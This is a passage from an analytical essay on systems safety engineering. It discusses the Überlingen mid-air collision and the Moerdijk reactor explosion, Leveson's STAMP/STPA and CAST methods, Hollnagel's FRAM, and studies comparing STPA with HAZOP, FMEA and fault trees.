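TCAS didn't receive the controller's instruction, and it didn't send its own advice to the ground. The Boeing crew reported their descent by radio 23 seconds after receiving the advice, but the controller missed the message because other people were transmitting at the same time. A fault tree that multiplies the failure probabilities of two independent barriers leaves out this kind of accident, in which both barriers act and the second counteracts the first.

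It is hard to say whether the Tupolev crew did what they were supposed to do, because their airline's rules were inconsistent. The manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but the rules also prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice. When the controller and TCAS gave conflicting instructions, the crew could not comply with both rules. The BFU found that the international rules were also incomplete and partly contradictory, and recommended that pilots always follow TCAS unless doing so would be dangerous.

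In this respect Überlingen looks like a component interaction accident. The BFU found no sign that TCAS had malfunctioned and no technical defect in either plane. On the ground, however, several things had gone wrong:

- The controller failed to keep the planes seven miles apart, which was his job. He was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, an arrangement that managers had tolerated for years.
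- The backup telephone had a defect. He therefore couldn't phone the airport at Friedrichshafen about a delayed Airbus, which took up much of his attention in the last five minutes.
- Maintenance work had put the radar system into a reduced mode without its visual collision warning, and he didn't know that the warning was missing. An audible warning did sound 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it.

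A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger more than two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich. He couldn't get through because the main lines were out of service for the same maintenance work, and the system could not switch incoming calls to the backup automatically.

Some of these problems were component failures and others were gaps in planning. A working backup phone or a more alert controller might have saved everyone, so we can't say of Überlingen what Leveson says of the reactor, that more reliable parts would have made no difference. The conflict between the two safeguards was a flaw in the design of aviation, but other failures had to occur before it could kill anyone.

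### The explosion at Moerdijk

On 3 June 2014, a reactor exploded at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Aerossurance's *Moerdijk Explosion* (2015), an article based on the Dutch Safety Board's investigation, reports that the explosion injured two employees and that people heard the blasts 20 kilometres away.

Workers had just replaced the catalyst, a granular solid, and were restarting the plant. To warm the reactor, they circulated hot ethylbenzene, a liquid that was supposed only to carry heat. They had done this many times. *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk*, a summary by the Dutch engineers' society KIVI, explains that the company believed the liquid was safe because of a 1977 test with an older catalyst. This time the ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst. The reaction released heat, which sped up the reaction, and the reactor began to fill with gas.

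Normally the gas would have gone to the flare, a tall burner that disposes of waste gas. But a protection device closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where it could rain down as burning drops. The device worked as designed, but it also trapped the gas. The pressure rose until the reactor burst, throwing pieces 250 metres.

The catalyst, the heating liquid and the protection device all behaved as designed, and the reactor broke only because of the pressure. The operators had to increase the heating by hand during the restart, and the control software made this harder. Leveson notes that the software's developers had deliberately included features that left the operators less able to control the reaction. One lesson the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws from the accident is that control systems must keep a process stable during start-up as well as in normal running.

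In a talk described in KIVI's *Boom what happened*, Shell's principal technical safety engineer explained that the hazard testing programme had left out this reaction because its designers considered the liquid inert. The equipment met its specifications, but NL Times' *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion* (2019) reports that a Dutch court found the company guilty of breaking workplace safety and environmental laws because it had not done enough to prevent such an accident. The judgment also covered a later leak of toxic gas at the same site.

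### Is a wrong specification a failure?

Critics can object that "no component failed" is only a matter of definition. Somebody gave the reactor's computer a bad instruction, and somebody left a sentence out of the lander's software specification. In everyday English, both are failures. Under Perrow's broader definition of failure, this whole category of accidents might disappear.

Leveson answers that the distinction has practical consequences whatever we call it. An inspector who tested each component against its specification, knowing nothing about the rest of the system, would pass all three. The reactor's computer freezes the controls when it receives an alarm, the lander's software reports a landing after two positive readings from a healthy sensor, and the outlet to the flare at Moerdijk closes when the liquid level rises. More of these tests would not prevent the accidents, and neither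 would installing a second copy of each component. Someone has to change what the components are supposed to do, and knowing what to change requires looking at the rest of the system.

This seems right to me as an answer about repairs, though it leaves Leveson's own definition of failure in some difficulty.

She defines failure as a component's inability to perform its *intended* function, and says that the component's requirements determine that function. The two parts of this definition conflict in the lander's case. The software met its written requirements, but JPL found that it "did not behave in the manner intended", since the designers had meant it to ignore sensor readings taken above 40 metres.

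Leveson writes in her 2026 paper that software causes losses when it does exactly what its developers intended. That describes the reactor's computer but not the lander's. Her older slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, cover more cases. In them, she lists three ways in which "correct" software can be unsafe. It may carry out a dangerous requirement, its requirements may omit something that safety depends on, or it may do something unintended that the requirements don't mention. The reactor is an example of the first, and the lander is an example of the other two.

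The simplest solution is to drop the word "intended" and count only departures from a written specification, but then whether a component failed depends on what somebody happened to write down. If the lander's software specification had included the missing sentence, the same code would have crashed the same spacecraft, and we would call it a component failure. A company could also reduce its count of component failures by deleting requirements. Leveson accepts part of this point when she says that a component with no requirements, "either specified or assumed", cannot fail. But if assumed requirements count, the critics' objection returns, because everyone on the project surely assumed that the engines would run until the lander reached the ground.

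Whether a component failed also depends on where we draw the system boundary. If we draw it around the whole lander project, the engineers are components too. One of their tasks was to carry every relevant system requirement over into the software specification, and they missed one. That was a component failure by the same standard under which the software did not fail. At Moerdijk, none of the equipment failed until the reactor burst, but a system that covers Dutch industry and its laws includes a company that broke those laws.

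The objection is therefore partly right. "No component failed" is true only relative to a specification and a boundary, and it does not mean that nobody made a mistake or that nobody is to blame. Accident investigators often deliberately set blame aside. The BFU states that its only purpose is to prevent future accidents, and the official Dutch report on Moerdijk, Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid's *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), likewise separates the search for causes from the question of guilt. A court has to ask whether Shell did its duty, but an engineer who wants to prevent the next explosion also needs to know that a more reliable protection device would not help.

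Leveson says that these accidents are becoming more common as designs grow more complex, which is plausible, but four striking cases can't establish a trend. In 2026 she wrote that most software-related losses "today" result from errors in requirements, citing her own earlier book and a study from 1992. These accidents would also be difficult to count, since a single one, such as Überlingen, can include a conflict between working safeguards, a broken telephone and a controller who looked at the wrong screen.

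Missing rules are difficult to find before an accident, which is a problem for anyone who defends component methods by arguing that engineers only need to write better specifications. After each of these accidents, somebody could state the missing rule in a sentence: increase the cooling water before freezing the controls, clear the old landing record, follow TCAS, test the liquid with the new catalyst. The first two are instructions for a single component. The lander's engineers came close to finding their rule beforehand. After NASA lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, JPL assembled more than fifty senior experts to look for anything that might go wrong with the landing. Their fault tree included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. They asked about it, and the contractor's description of the software and its testing satisfied them. JPL dates their final report to 1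 December, two days before the landing.

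## Safety as a control problem in STAMP and STPA

Leveson designed STAMP and STPA to help engineers find missing rules before an accident exposes them. STAMP treats accidents as a loss of control over a system's behaviour, and STPA is a four-step procedure based on that view.

### Constraints and control loops

STAMP starts from safety constraints, the conditions that must hold for a system to avoid a hazard. At the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984, the constraint was that water must never touch the chemical methyl isocyanate.

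Designers derive detailed constraints from general ones. Each design decision creates a new constraint, which somebody has to notice and pass on. Leveson's book illustrates this with the batch reactor whose computer froze its controls at the wrong moment. She begins with a limit on the reactor's temperature. If the designers decide to cool the reactor with a condenser, water must flow into the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. If they also put a computer in charge of the valves, the program must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open.

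Some controls, which Leveson calls *passive*, enforce a constraint just by being there. On old railways, for example, a weight pulled the signal arm to "stop" if the cable broke. An *active* control has to detect a problem, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond, all before a loss occurs. The reactor's designers could have fitted a mechanical interlock that held the catalyst valve shut while the water valve was closed, but they used a computer instead. Computers are more flexible, but they give designers more opportunities to make mistakes.

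Active controls work through a feedback loop. A *controller* sends commands, called *control actions*, to a *controlled process* and receives *feedback* about the results. In a heated room, the thermostat is the controller and the room is the controlled process. The thermostat switches on the heater, receives temperature readings from a sensor, and switches the heater off when the room reaches the chosen temperature.

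Leveson lists four things that every controller needs. A thermostat, for example, has a goal (20 degrees), a means of acting (the heater), a means of observing (the sensor) and a *process model*, which holds little more than the current temperature and the setting. A person's process model is a mental model. Engineers often say that a computer "believes" something about the process, meaning that the software has stored a value, which may be wrong. A controller also needs a *control algorithm*, or rule for choosing commands. People choose commands using training, procedures and judgment.

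"Control" has a broad meaning in STAMP and STPA. In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) count spare components, maintenance, insurance, courts, culture and self-interest as forms of control. Leveson, in *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, describes the leaking rubber seal on the space shuttle *Challenger* as a part that did not control the release of gas. Because an investigator can describe any loss as a failure of control in this sense, no accident could count as evidence against STAMP. STAMP is therefore better understood as a way of describing accidents than as a theory that accidents could refute. It is useful if it leads people to ask questions they would otherwise miss.

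### From valves to legislatures

The same loop can describe people and organizations. A computer controls the valves, an operator controls the computer, and a manager controls the operator through instructions and staffing. Above the company, regulators issue standards and certificates, and legislatures pass laws. Commands go down this hierarchy, and feedback comes back up as sensor readings, test results, incident reports and public hearings.

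Leveson draws one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it, with links between them. An aircraft manufacturer has to tell airlines the assumptions in its safety analysis about how they would fly and maintain the plane, and the airlines have to report back if those assumptions prove false. Assumptions can become false over time. For example, the designers of heart pacemakers expected patients to be adults who would lie quietly while a doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began to implant pacemakers in children, so the hazard analysis needed review.

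Feedback also takes time. Canadian water utilities add chlorine to drinking water to kill bacteria, then measure how much remains. This measurement quickly indicates possible contamination, but utilities also need laboratory tests of water samples, which are slower and more accurate. Delays are much longer at the top of the hierarchy, where a standard can take years to revise while the technology it covers continues to change.

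Managers need process models too. A refinery manager, for example, needs to know the condition of the safety equipment and how well the staff are trained. Developers can be wrong about their own work. A typing error in the data for a Titan rocket's upper stage ruined the launch of a Milstar military satellite. Each group involved in testing thought another group had tested the software with the real data, but none had.

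A line of control on the diagram doesn't mean that the controlled party must always obey. Air traffic controllers direct pilots, but Leveson and Thomas note that pilots may refuse an instruction in order to keep a flight safe. Control need not be authoritarian either, since a manager can set an objective and let the staff decide how to meet it. Leveson doesn't insist on a government regulator, as long as someone in the system has each necessary responsibility.

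### How control breaks down

Sometimes nobody has imposed the constraint. Leveson and Thomas describe a US Navy pilot who tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front of him, as planned for a test. Apparently nobody knew that the software would choose a different missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the way of the dummy, so the software fired a live missile. The designers had given the software a rule for getting a clear shot but no rule against replacing a dummy with a live weapon.

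In other accidents the process model is wrong. Thomas, Leveson's colleague at MIT, gives the example of a Learjet 60 that crashed in South Carolina in September 2008. A tyre exploded during take-off and damaged sensors on the landing gear. The pilots tried to stop by reversing the engines' thrust, but the computer's process model indicated that the plane was in flight, when reverse thrust is dangerous. The computer overrode the command and increased forward thrust. Thomas writes that the control system operated "exactly as designed". Even so, the damaged sensors show that component failures can start this kind of accident.

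A process model can also be wrong because feedback is missing or misleading. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* could not see the ferry's bow doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them, so he assumed they were closed. At Three Mile Island, an indicator showed the electrical command sent to a valve rather than the valve's position.

Leveson and Thomas give a less deadly example from a flight simulator at the University of Graz. Pilots kept breaking its brake pedals, though the same pedals lasted well in real aircraft. A real plane dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator didn't reproduce this movement, so the pilots kept pressing. Changing the software would give them this feedback, while stronger pedals would only treat the symptom.

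Two controllers can also work against each other, as the air traffic controller and the collision avoidance system did over Überlingen. On an Airbus A320 approaching Bangalore, the pilot switched off his flight director, a guidance system, and assumed the copilot would do the same, but the copilot left his on. As a result, the plane entered a descent mode in which the automatic throttle did not hold its speed, which contributed to a crash short of the runway.

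Leveson cites a study of the steel industry in which 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where people shared control of the same activity, although these areas made up only a small part of the plants. Gaps between controllers can be as dangerous as overlaps. At one steelworks, a signal between the blast furnace and transport departments stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it.

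Many accidents combine several of these problems. On 15 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighter pilots thought the helicopters were Iraqi. The fighters had new jam-resistant radios, whose transmissions the helicopters' older radios could not receive. The pilots had a list of aircraft types that required the old radio mode, but the helicopters weren't on it. On the radar plane overhead, a surveillance officer thought she was responsible only for aircraft south of the 36th parallel. The controller for the northern area thought the surveillance officer was tracking aircraft there as well.

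The investigation identified 130 factors. The military court-martialled one officer, who was acquitted. Leveson concludes that such accidents have no "root cause", only a control structure that was inadequate to enforce the constraints. This view avoids the problem with event chains, which let an investigator stop at whichever link is convenient. But someone with a limited budget still has to decide which of the 130 factors to fix first.

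### Risk without probability

Engineers usually set such priorities by estimating how likely each loss is and how bad it would be. In her 2026 paper, Leveson instead defines risk in STAMP by "the power of the controls to enforce the safety constraints". A reactor with a well-designed interlock, accurate flow meters and trained operators would have low risk in this sense. An analyst would judge this by examining the controls, without calculating the chance of an explosion.

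Leveson's main reason is that software and design errors don't occur at random. She also distrusts the numbers that engineers produce. The maker of the batteries in Boeing's 787 expected a battery cell to vent once in ten million flight hours. By Leveson's count, two battery fires occurred in the first 50,000. At the predicted rate, the expected number was

50,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.005.

If the events were independent, the chance of two or more was about 0.005² / 2, or one in 80,000, so the prediction was almost certainly wrong. Leveson complains that engineers can't verify such figures until after a loss, but the battery maker's figure was precise enough that two fires could discredit it. The claim that a plant has powerful controls is harder to disprove, because "power" has no unit or agreed scale.

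Giving up probability also makes it harder to compare dangers. The batch reactor's program is entirely predictable, but the alarms that trigger it still have a frequency. Suppose again that an alarm has a 1 in 480 chance of coming at the dangerous minute. With two alarms a year, one reactor would have a dangerous alarm about once in 240 years. A company with a hundred such reactors would have one about every two and a half years, and would want to fix the program quickly.

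Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the results of STPA by the losses they lead to. That separates deaths from lost revenue, but it doesn't help a team rank fifty scenarios that could all kill someone. But the company could calculate how often dangerous alarms occurred only after somebody had noticed the dangerous minute. A team can use STPA to find such scenarios and then estimate how often they will occur, where it has data for a sensible estimate.

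### STPA on the batch reactor

The first step of STPA is to list the losses and hazards. Thomas, in *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, names two losses for the reactor: deaths from exposure to toxic chemicals, and economic loss. His hazards are:

- H-1: the plant releases a toxic chemical.
- H-2: the plant cannot make its product.

Leveson and Thomas count a toxic release as a hazard even if the wind usually blows the gas away from the town, because the engineers cannot control the wind. They advise analysts to list no more than about ten hazards and not to name components in them. A team that started with "the water valve sticks" would think about broken valves before considering anything else.

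The analyst turns each hazard into a constraint by reversing it. H-1 becomes "the plant must not release toxic chemicals". The analyst can also add a constraint on what must happen if prevention fails, such as detecting a release and protecting the people nearby. For the reactor, it helps to state H-1 in more detail as "catalyst is reacting without enough cooling".

The second step is to draw the control structure. Thomas puts the operator, who can start and stop the process, at the top. The computer is below the operator and opens and closes the water and catalyst valves, which act on the plant at the bottom. Information about the plant's state comes back up. For this accident we also need the signal that reports low oil in the gearbox and the alarm that the computer sends to the operator.

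Even this simple diagram leaves open whether the computer receives a measurement of the water flow or only a record of the commands it has sent to the valve. Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the structure sometimes makes such gaps obvious, and that a team can start before it knows all the answers.

The third step is to look for *unsafe control actions*, the commands that lead to a hazard in some context. The analyst considers each command under four headings. The table below adapts Thomas's analysis of two of the computer's commands. X is a time limit that the designers must determine. The entries on lost production and excess catalyst are additions, because Thomas leaves those cells blank.

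| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong timing or order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release catalyst | The computer does not release catalyst when a batch is due (H-2) | The computer releases catalyst when cooling water is not flowing (H-1) | The computer releases catalyst more than X seconds before it opens the water (H-1) | The computer keeps releasing catalyst after the full dose, and the reaction produces more heat than the condenser can remove (H-1) |
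| Open cooling water | The computer does not open the water when catalyst is in the reactor (H-1) | No hazard found, since extra cooling does no harm here | The computer opens the water more than X seconds after it releases catalyst (H-1) | The computer stops opening the water valve before it is fully open, with catalyst in the reactor (H-1) |

Each entry must state the actual conditions that make the command dangerous, such as "when cooling water is not flowing." "When the computer wrongly records the valve as open" describes a possible cause, which belongs in the fourth step. Analysts must also include a dangerous command even if a safeguard such as a relief valve might prevent the loss, because in the worst case the safeguard won't work.

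Leveson and Thomas call the four headings "provably complete", though the handbook gives no proof. The claim is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. Even with complete headings, an analyst can leave out entries, for example by considering "not given" but overlooking a situation in which the command is necessary.

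The wording of an entry also matters. Most of Thomas's entries for the reactor refer to whether the catalyst valve is open. The table here refers to catalyst in the reactor, because the reaction can continue after the valve has closed. Leveson's rule that the water valve must be open whenever the catalyst valve is open has another weakness, because a barely open water valve would satisfy it. Her interlock could therefore have allowed what happened in the accident, when cooling water was flowing but not fast enough. Her slides instead require the water valve to be fully open.

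### Finding the alarm rule

The fourth step is to find *loss scenarios*, which explain how the hazard could come about. Analysts ask why a controller might give an unsafe command, and why a safe command might not take effect. The alarm rule belongs with the last cell of the table, in which the computer stops opening the water valve too soon. Several scenarios could lead there:

- The computer's process model is wrong. It records the valve as fully open because it has sent the command, although the valve has opened only halfway.
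- The feedback is late. The flow meter is still reporting an earlier, higher flow.
- The control algorithm is unsafe. It tells the computer to leave every control as it is after an alarm, and an alarm arrives while the valve is opening.
- The operator presses "stop", and the program halts the water along with everything else.

The third scenario describes the accident. The analyst can find it by comparing the alarm rule with the need for more cooling, without having to imagine a gearbox that is low on oil. The fourth scenario is equally dangerous, and a team that corrected only the alarm rule after the accident might leave the problem with the stop button unfixed.

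Safe commands can also fail to have their intended effect. The computer may signal the valve to open fully, but the valve may stick or the water supply may have lost pressure. STPA therefore still covers ordinary component failures.

Together, these scenarios lead to constraints such as the following:

- The computer must not release catalyst until a flow meter confirms full cooling.
- While catalyst is reacting, the computer must keep the cooling water at full flow, whatever alarm or command it receives.
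- If the flow drops, the computer must stop adding catalyst and warn the operator within a stated time.
- After an alarm, the computer may freeze the controls only if the plant can safely remain in its present state.

The first constraint would have prevented this accident on its own, because the water would already have been at full flow when the alarm sounded. Leveson's slides similarly require the water valve to be fully open before the catalyst valve opens, but the next line allows the water valve to finish opening up to X seconds afterward. The first rule makes the second unnecessary, but it is too strict if the process needs the water flow to increase gradually. In that case, STPA shows the team that it needs a value for X, but a chemist has to determine that value by working out how long the reaction can safely go without full cooling.

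The alarm rule is easy to find when we already know about the accident. A team that didn't know about it might fill in the right cell of the table, think of a sticking valve and move on. The constraint to keep cooling at full flow would still help if someone later compared it with the instruction to freeze the controls, because they could then see that the two conflict.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, a set of 2016 lecture notes, includes a more rigorous version of the third step that relies less on imagination. The analyst lists the variables in the controller's process model and checks the command in every combination of their values. For the reactor, catalyst could be present or absent, the water valve could be closed, partly open or fully open, and the alarm could be on or off. This gives

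2 × 3 × 2 = 12

combinations. One of them is "catalyst present, water valve partly open, alarm on", and an analyst who considers it has to ask what the computer should do next. The approach works only if somebody includes the alarm among the variables, and the list grows quickly. Ten variables with three values each would give 59,049 combinations for a single command. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, has also introduced a new approach to the fourth step.

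An analysis of single component failures could easily miss the danger in the alarm rule. In a failure modes and effects analysis, the row for the gearbox might read "low oil: computer sounds alarm and holds controls, operators investigate", which looks like a minor fault with a sensible response. The row for the water valve would cover sticking and leaking, and the row for the computer a crash or a loss of power. No row would cover a working computer that follows its instructions, or low oil in the minute after the catalyst enters.

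An experienced analyst could still find the problem by asking what low oil would do at each stage of a batch. A HAZOP team, which examines deviations such as "less flow", would go directly to the danger of too little cooling water. The team would then have to consider the program, as well as the pump and the valve, as a possible cause. STPA, by contrast, makes the computer's commands the subject of the analysis, so a team that follows the method cannot leave the program out.

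### Past accidents and everyday work

Investigators can apply the same model after an accident using Leveson's method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). For each controller in the hierarchy, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable at the time.

In her 2026 paper, Leveson uses CAST to analyse the explosion at Shell's plant in Moerdijk. The operators kept heating a reactor that was already too hot because they thought it was warming up too slowly, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect its hot spots. The operators expected alarms and pressure changes during a restart, and like the designers, they believed a runaway reaction was impossible.

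The next question is why they believed this and who could have corrected them. Operators without enough experience had written the restart instructions, and no safety specialist had reviewed them. The new catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites, though without explosions. Partly because they had few resources, Dutch regulators mainly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper. Each answer points to a control that Shell or the government could improve, whereas blaming operator error would have led only to more training or a dismissal.

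The analysis is weaker at the higher levels. Leveson admits that some of her explanations for management decisions are guesses, because the original investigators did not ask the managers the questions that CAST requires. The official report doesn't explain, for example, why the control system gave the operators so little help during a restart.

FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) is another systems method, but it starts from everyday work. Its inventor, the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, argues that people constantly adjust what they do to suit the time, tools and information they have. These adjustments usually help, but sometimes several ordinary variations combine to cause an accident. He calls this *functional resonance*, by analogy with small pushes that build up a large swing.

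A FRAM analyst describes work as a set of functions, such as "increase the cooling water" and "respond to an alarm". Each function has six aspects: its input, its output, the conditions it needs to start, the resources it uses, whatever controls it, and its timing. The analyst then asks how each function varies on normal days and how these variations could affect one another. At the reactor, alarms arrive at different points in the batch, and operators respond faster on some days than others. A FRAM analyst might find the accident by noticing that an early alarm and a slow response together leave the cooling unfinished. An STPA analyst would instead look for commands that violate a constraint, however rare. STPA leads more directly to requirements for a program, while FRAM may reveal more about how operators cope with a program that doesn't suit their work.

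The wider philosophy behind FRAM, which Hollnagel calls Safety-II, emphasizes learning from what goes right. Leveson strongly opposes it. In *Safety III* (2020), she calls it "a giant step backward" and says it puts too much weight on operators' behaviour and too little on design. She also accuses Hollnagel of misrepresenting engineers, for instance by claiming that they describe people's successes and failures in the same way as those of equipment. She asks for examples of engineers doing this.

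In Leveson's own handbook, Thomas writes that in the table of unsafe control actions "humans are treated in the same way as other types of system components". This conveniently lets a single table cover both a pilot and a brake computer, and the later search for scenarios does consider training, procedures and experience. But Leveson wrote in 2011 that treating people's values and other influences on their decisions as inputs to a controller oversimplifies them. She and Hollnagel may also disagree less about practice than her tone suggests. She complains that he spends 200 pages attacking current safety methods and then recommends keeping them and adding the study of successful work.

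## How well STPA finds hazards compared with other methods

The batch reactor is a poor test of STPA, because we already knew what caused the accident. A better test would give an unfamiliar design to several equally skilled teams, some using STPA and some using older methods, and count the real flaws each team found. Researchers have rarely managed this. Leveson complains in her 2026 paper that many published comparisons involve very simple systems, or compare experienced HAZOP teams with people new to STPA.

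### A hydrogen fire at a fertilizer plant

Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP so far. It concerns the system that removes carbon dioxide at a fertilizer plant. Before the plant opened, a HAZOP team of experts from several disciplines examined the system and produced 436 actions, mostly about interlocks, alarms, procedures and conditions such as "no flow". Independent reviewers then checked the results for gaps.

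The plant had a hydrogen fire after it started operating. The fire happened partly because the design did not require the seal gas supply valve to close whenever the methanator, one of the plant's reactors, shut down automatically. The HAZOP team had not noticed this omission.

A second team then analysed the same system with STPA. Its members didn't know about the fire and could use only information from before the plant opened. The team had less than half the people and time that the HAZOP team had, and it knew less about the system. It still identified the causes of the fire and the corrections the plant needed. Both teams found ordinary problems such as blocked valves, but the HAZOP team paid too little attention to missing rules in the software, conflicting commands, and operators' mistaken assumptions about the automation.

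This is the best evidence for STPA, because the team found a real and costly flaw that experts had missed. But it covers only one plant, with one team per method, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the people. The comparison also favoured STPA because the HAZOP team had already missed the cause of the fire when the researchers brought in the STPA team. On that flaw, STPA could only match HAZOP or do better. A fair comparison would include plants where a HAZOP team had caught a serious flaw, to see whether an STPA team would catch it too.

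The STPA team could also ask questions about the system that came up during the analysis. The answers contained only information from before the fire, but whoever gave them may have known what happened and could have hinted at it by answering some questions more carefully than others. Leveson doesn't report how many recommendations the team made, and the more it made, the less impressive it is that one of them identified the right valve.

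The people reporting the result also have ties to the method. Leveson invented STPA, and her co-author Thomas appears to have helped write the study, though her reference list garbles the authors' names.

### Students, cars and mines

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA. They divided 21 students at random into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, or the TCAS collision avoidance system. After two hours of training and up to two hours of work, the group wrote a single list of safety requirements for the software. The averages were:

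| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.63 | 94 |
| Fault tree | 0.231 | 0.40 | 88 |

The students took longest with STPA but also reported the most requirements. They still reported about 10 percent more requirements per minute with STPA than with FMEA. They did not find STPA significantly harder to understand or use than the other methods.

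Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which usually means the share of the right answers that somebody found. They had no list of right answers, so they divided the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three. If two groups using different methods had both written "the doors must stay shut while the train is moving", that requirement should count once in the total but once for each method, so the three shares would add up to more than 1. They add up to exactly 1.000. Either no two groups wrote the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the researchers counted duplicates separately. The column therefore shows which groups wrote the most requirements, and we don't know how many of those would have prevented an accident.

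Each average also comes from just three lists, because the seven students in each group worked together. The researchers were not entirely neutral, since a student in their research group was developing software for STPA.

A comparison on a car's collision avoidance system gave STPA much less of an advantage. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, had one analyst use STPA and another use FMEA without seeing the first analyst's results. They listed 22 and 21 hazards respectively, using the word loosely to include items such as a missing brake signal. Two of the STPA hazards each covered two on the FMEA list. That left 30 distinct hazards, of which 11 were on both lists, 11 came only from STPA and 8 came only from FMEA. (The article's text gives nine for STPA alone, but its table matching the two lists shows 11.)

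The two lists contained similar types of hazard, and the FMEA analyst found many software problems, although advocates of STPA had said the older methods could not find them. Only the STPA list included interaction hazards that were missing from the other list, and it explained causes in more detail. Leveson could object that the STPA analyst did not apply the method properly, because he treated readings from the car's sensors as commands, whereas in STPA they are feedback.

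Practitioners in the mining industry also saw little difference between the methods. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, describes three one-day workshops held in 2021, each with eight or nine people from the industry. Participants spent about 75 minutes on each of four methods, with STPA always last. The researchers concluded that all four produced "similar information". Participants rated STPA second for effectiveness, at 3.83 out of 5, but the other scores ranged only from 3.70 to 3.96. They rated STPA the hardest to learn, although many liked drawing the control diagram. These are opinions formed after a short trial, and one workshop produced no ratings because nobody collected the final survey.

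### When STPA comes second

Many of the most striking reports in favour of STPA come from projects that had already used another method. According to lecture slides by Kim, two people spent three months applying STPA to a US missile defence system that had already passed through standard hazard analysis. They found so many flaws that the government delayed deployment by six months to fix them. Kim also reports that Japan's space agency tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft and found everything in the existing fault tree, plus additional hazards.

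Nuclear engineers have had similar results. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who learned STPA in seminars and workshops used it to find real control-system flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. In a 2025 case study of a backup cooling system at Finland's Loviisa plant, analysts using STPA found all the hazard scenarios that earlier analysts had needed several methods to find.

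These cases show that STPA can improve on work that engineers had considered finished. They are weaker evidence that it is better than the older methods, because a second analysis often finds something new whatever the method. In the collision avoidance study, the FMEA followed the STPA and found eight hazards that the STPA analyst had missed.

The Electric Power Research Institute examined five hazard analysis methods for digital control systems, including STPA, HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees, and concluded that no single method was adequate. Hassall and colleagues likewise recommend combining methods. The evidence supports this advice better than it supports replacing HAZOP or FMEA with STPA.

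### Usefulness and emergence

Even if STPA found far more hazards than other methods, that would not show that safety is an emergent property. The missing rule at the fertilizer plant does illustrate that safety depends on interactions, since whether the seal gas valve should be open depends on what the methanator is doing. But two badly timed traffic lights illustrate the same point without comparing methods. If HAZOP teams had found every flaw and STPA teams none, safety would still depend on how valves and reactors interact, and HAZOP would be the better way to study those interactions.

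STPA might also work well because it makes analysts go through the software's commands one by one, which HAZOP doesn't require. This step has little to do with systems theory, and researchers could test its effect by giving a HAZOP team a checklist of software commands. If that team found the same flaws as an STPA team, the benefit would come from paying attention to the software, and engineers could get it without adopting STAMP.

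### Would another analyst find the same hazards?

Human factors researchers had participants apply STPA and two other systems methods on two occasions. The participants found the most risks with STPA, but their consistency between occasions and their agreement with a reference standard were only weak to moderate, and neither differed significantly among the three methods. If people do not reproduce their own results, different analysts are unlikely to agree closely, and a method is less useful if its results depend mainly on who applies it.

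CAST, Leveson's method for investigating accidents, has no clear advantage in consistency either. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared it with two rival methods and found no meaningful difference in how consistently analysts repeated their own work.

One remedy is a stricter procedure. In his MIT thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas acknowledged that people had been applying STPA ad hoc. He gave it a formal structure and showed how to automate parts of it. Two analysts could still choose different variables for the process model or disagree about which combinations are dangerous.

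Another remedy is to combine the work of several people. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, studied a different systems method and found that individuals did poorly, but that their pooled results were much better. Suppose each analyst has a 40 percent chance of noticing a particular hazard. If five analysts work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

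1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92.

Pooling analysts' results helps less if they all have the same training or start from the same faulty diagram, because they will tend to miss the same things. Pooling also collects everyone's false alarms. But when Dallat and Salmon had experts review false alarms, some looked like credible risks, so the reference standard in such a test may also be incomplete.

### Long lists without priorities

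STPA can also produce more results than a team can handle. Harel (2026), in *STPD*, argues that the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables in a system, so nobody can analyse them all. He thinks this makes STPA expensive and leaves its coverage uncertain. He proposes an extension in which designers define a limited set of operating scenarios and the running system checks that all its parts are following the same one.

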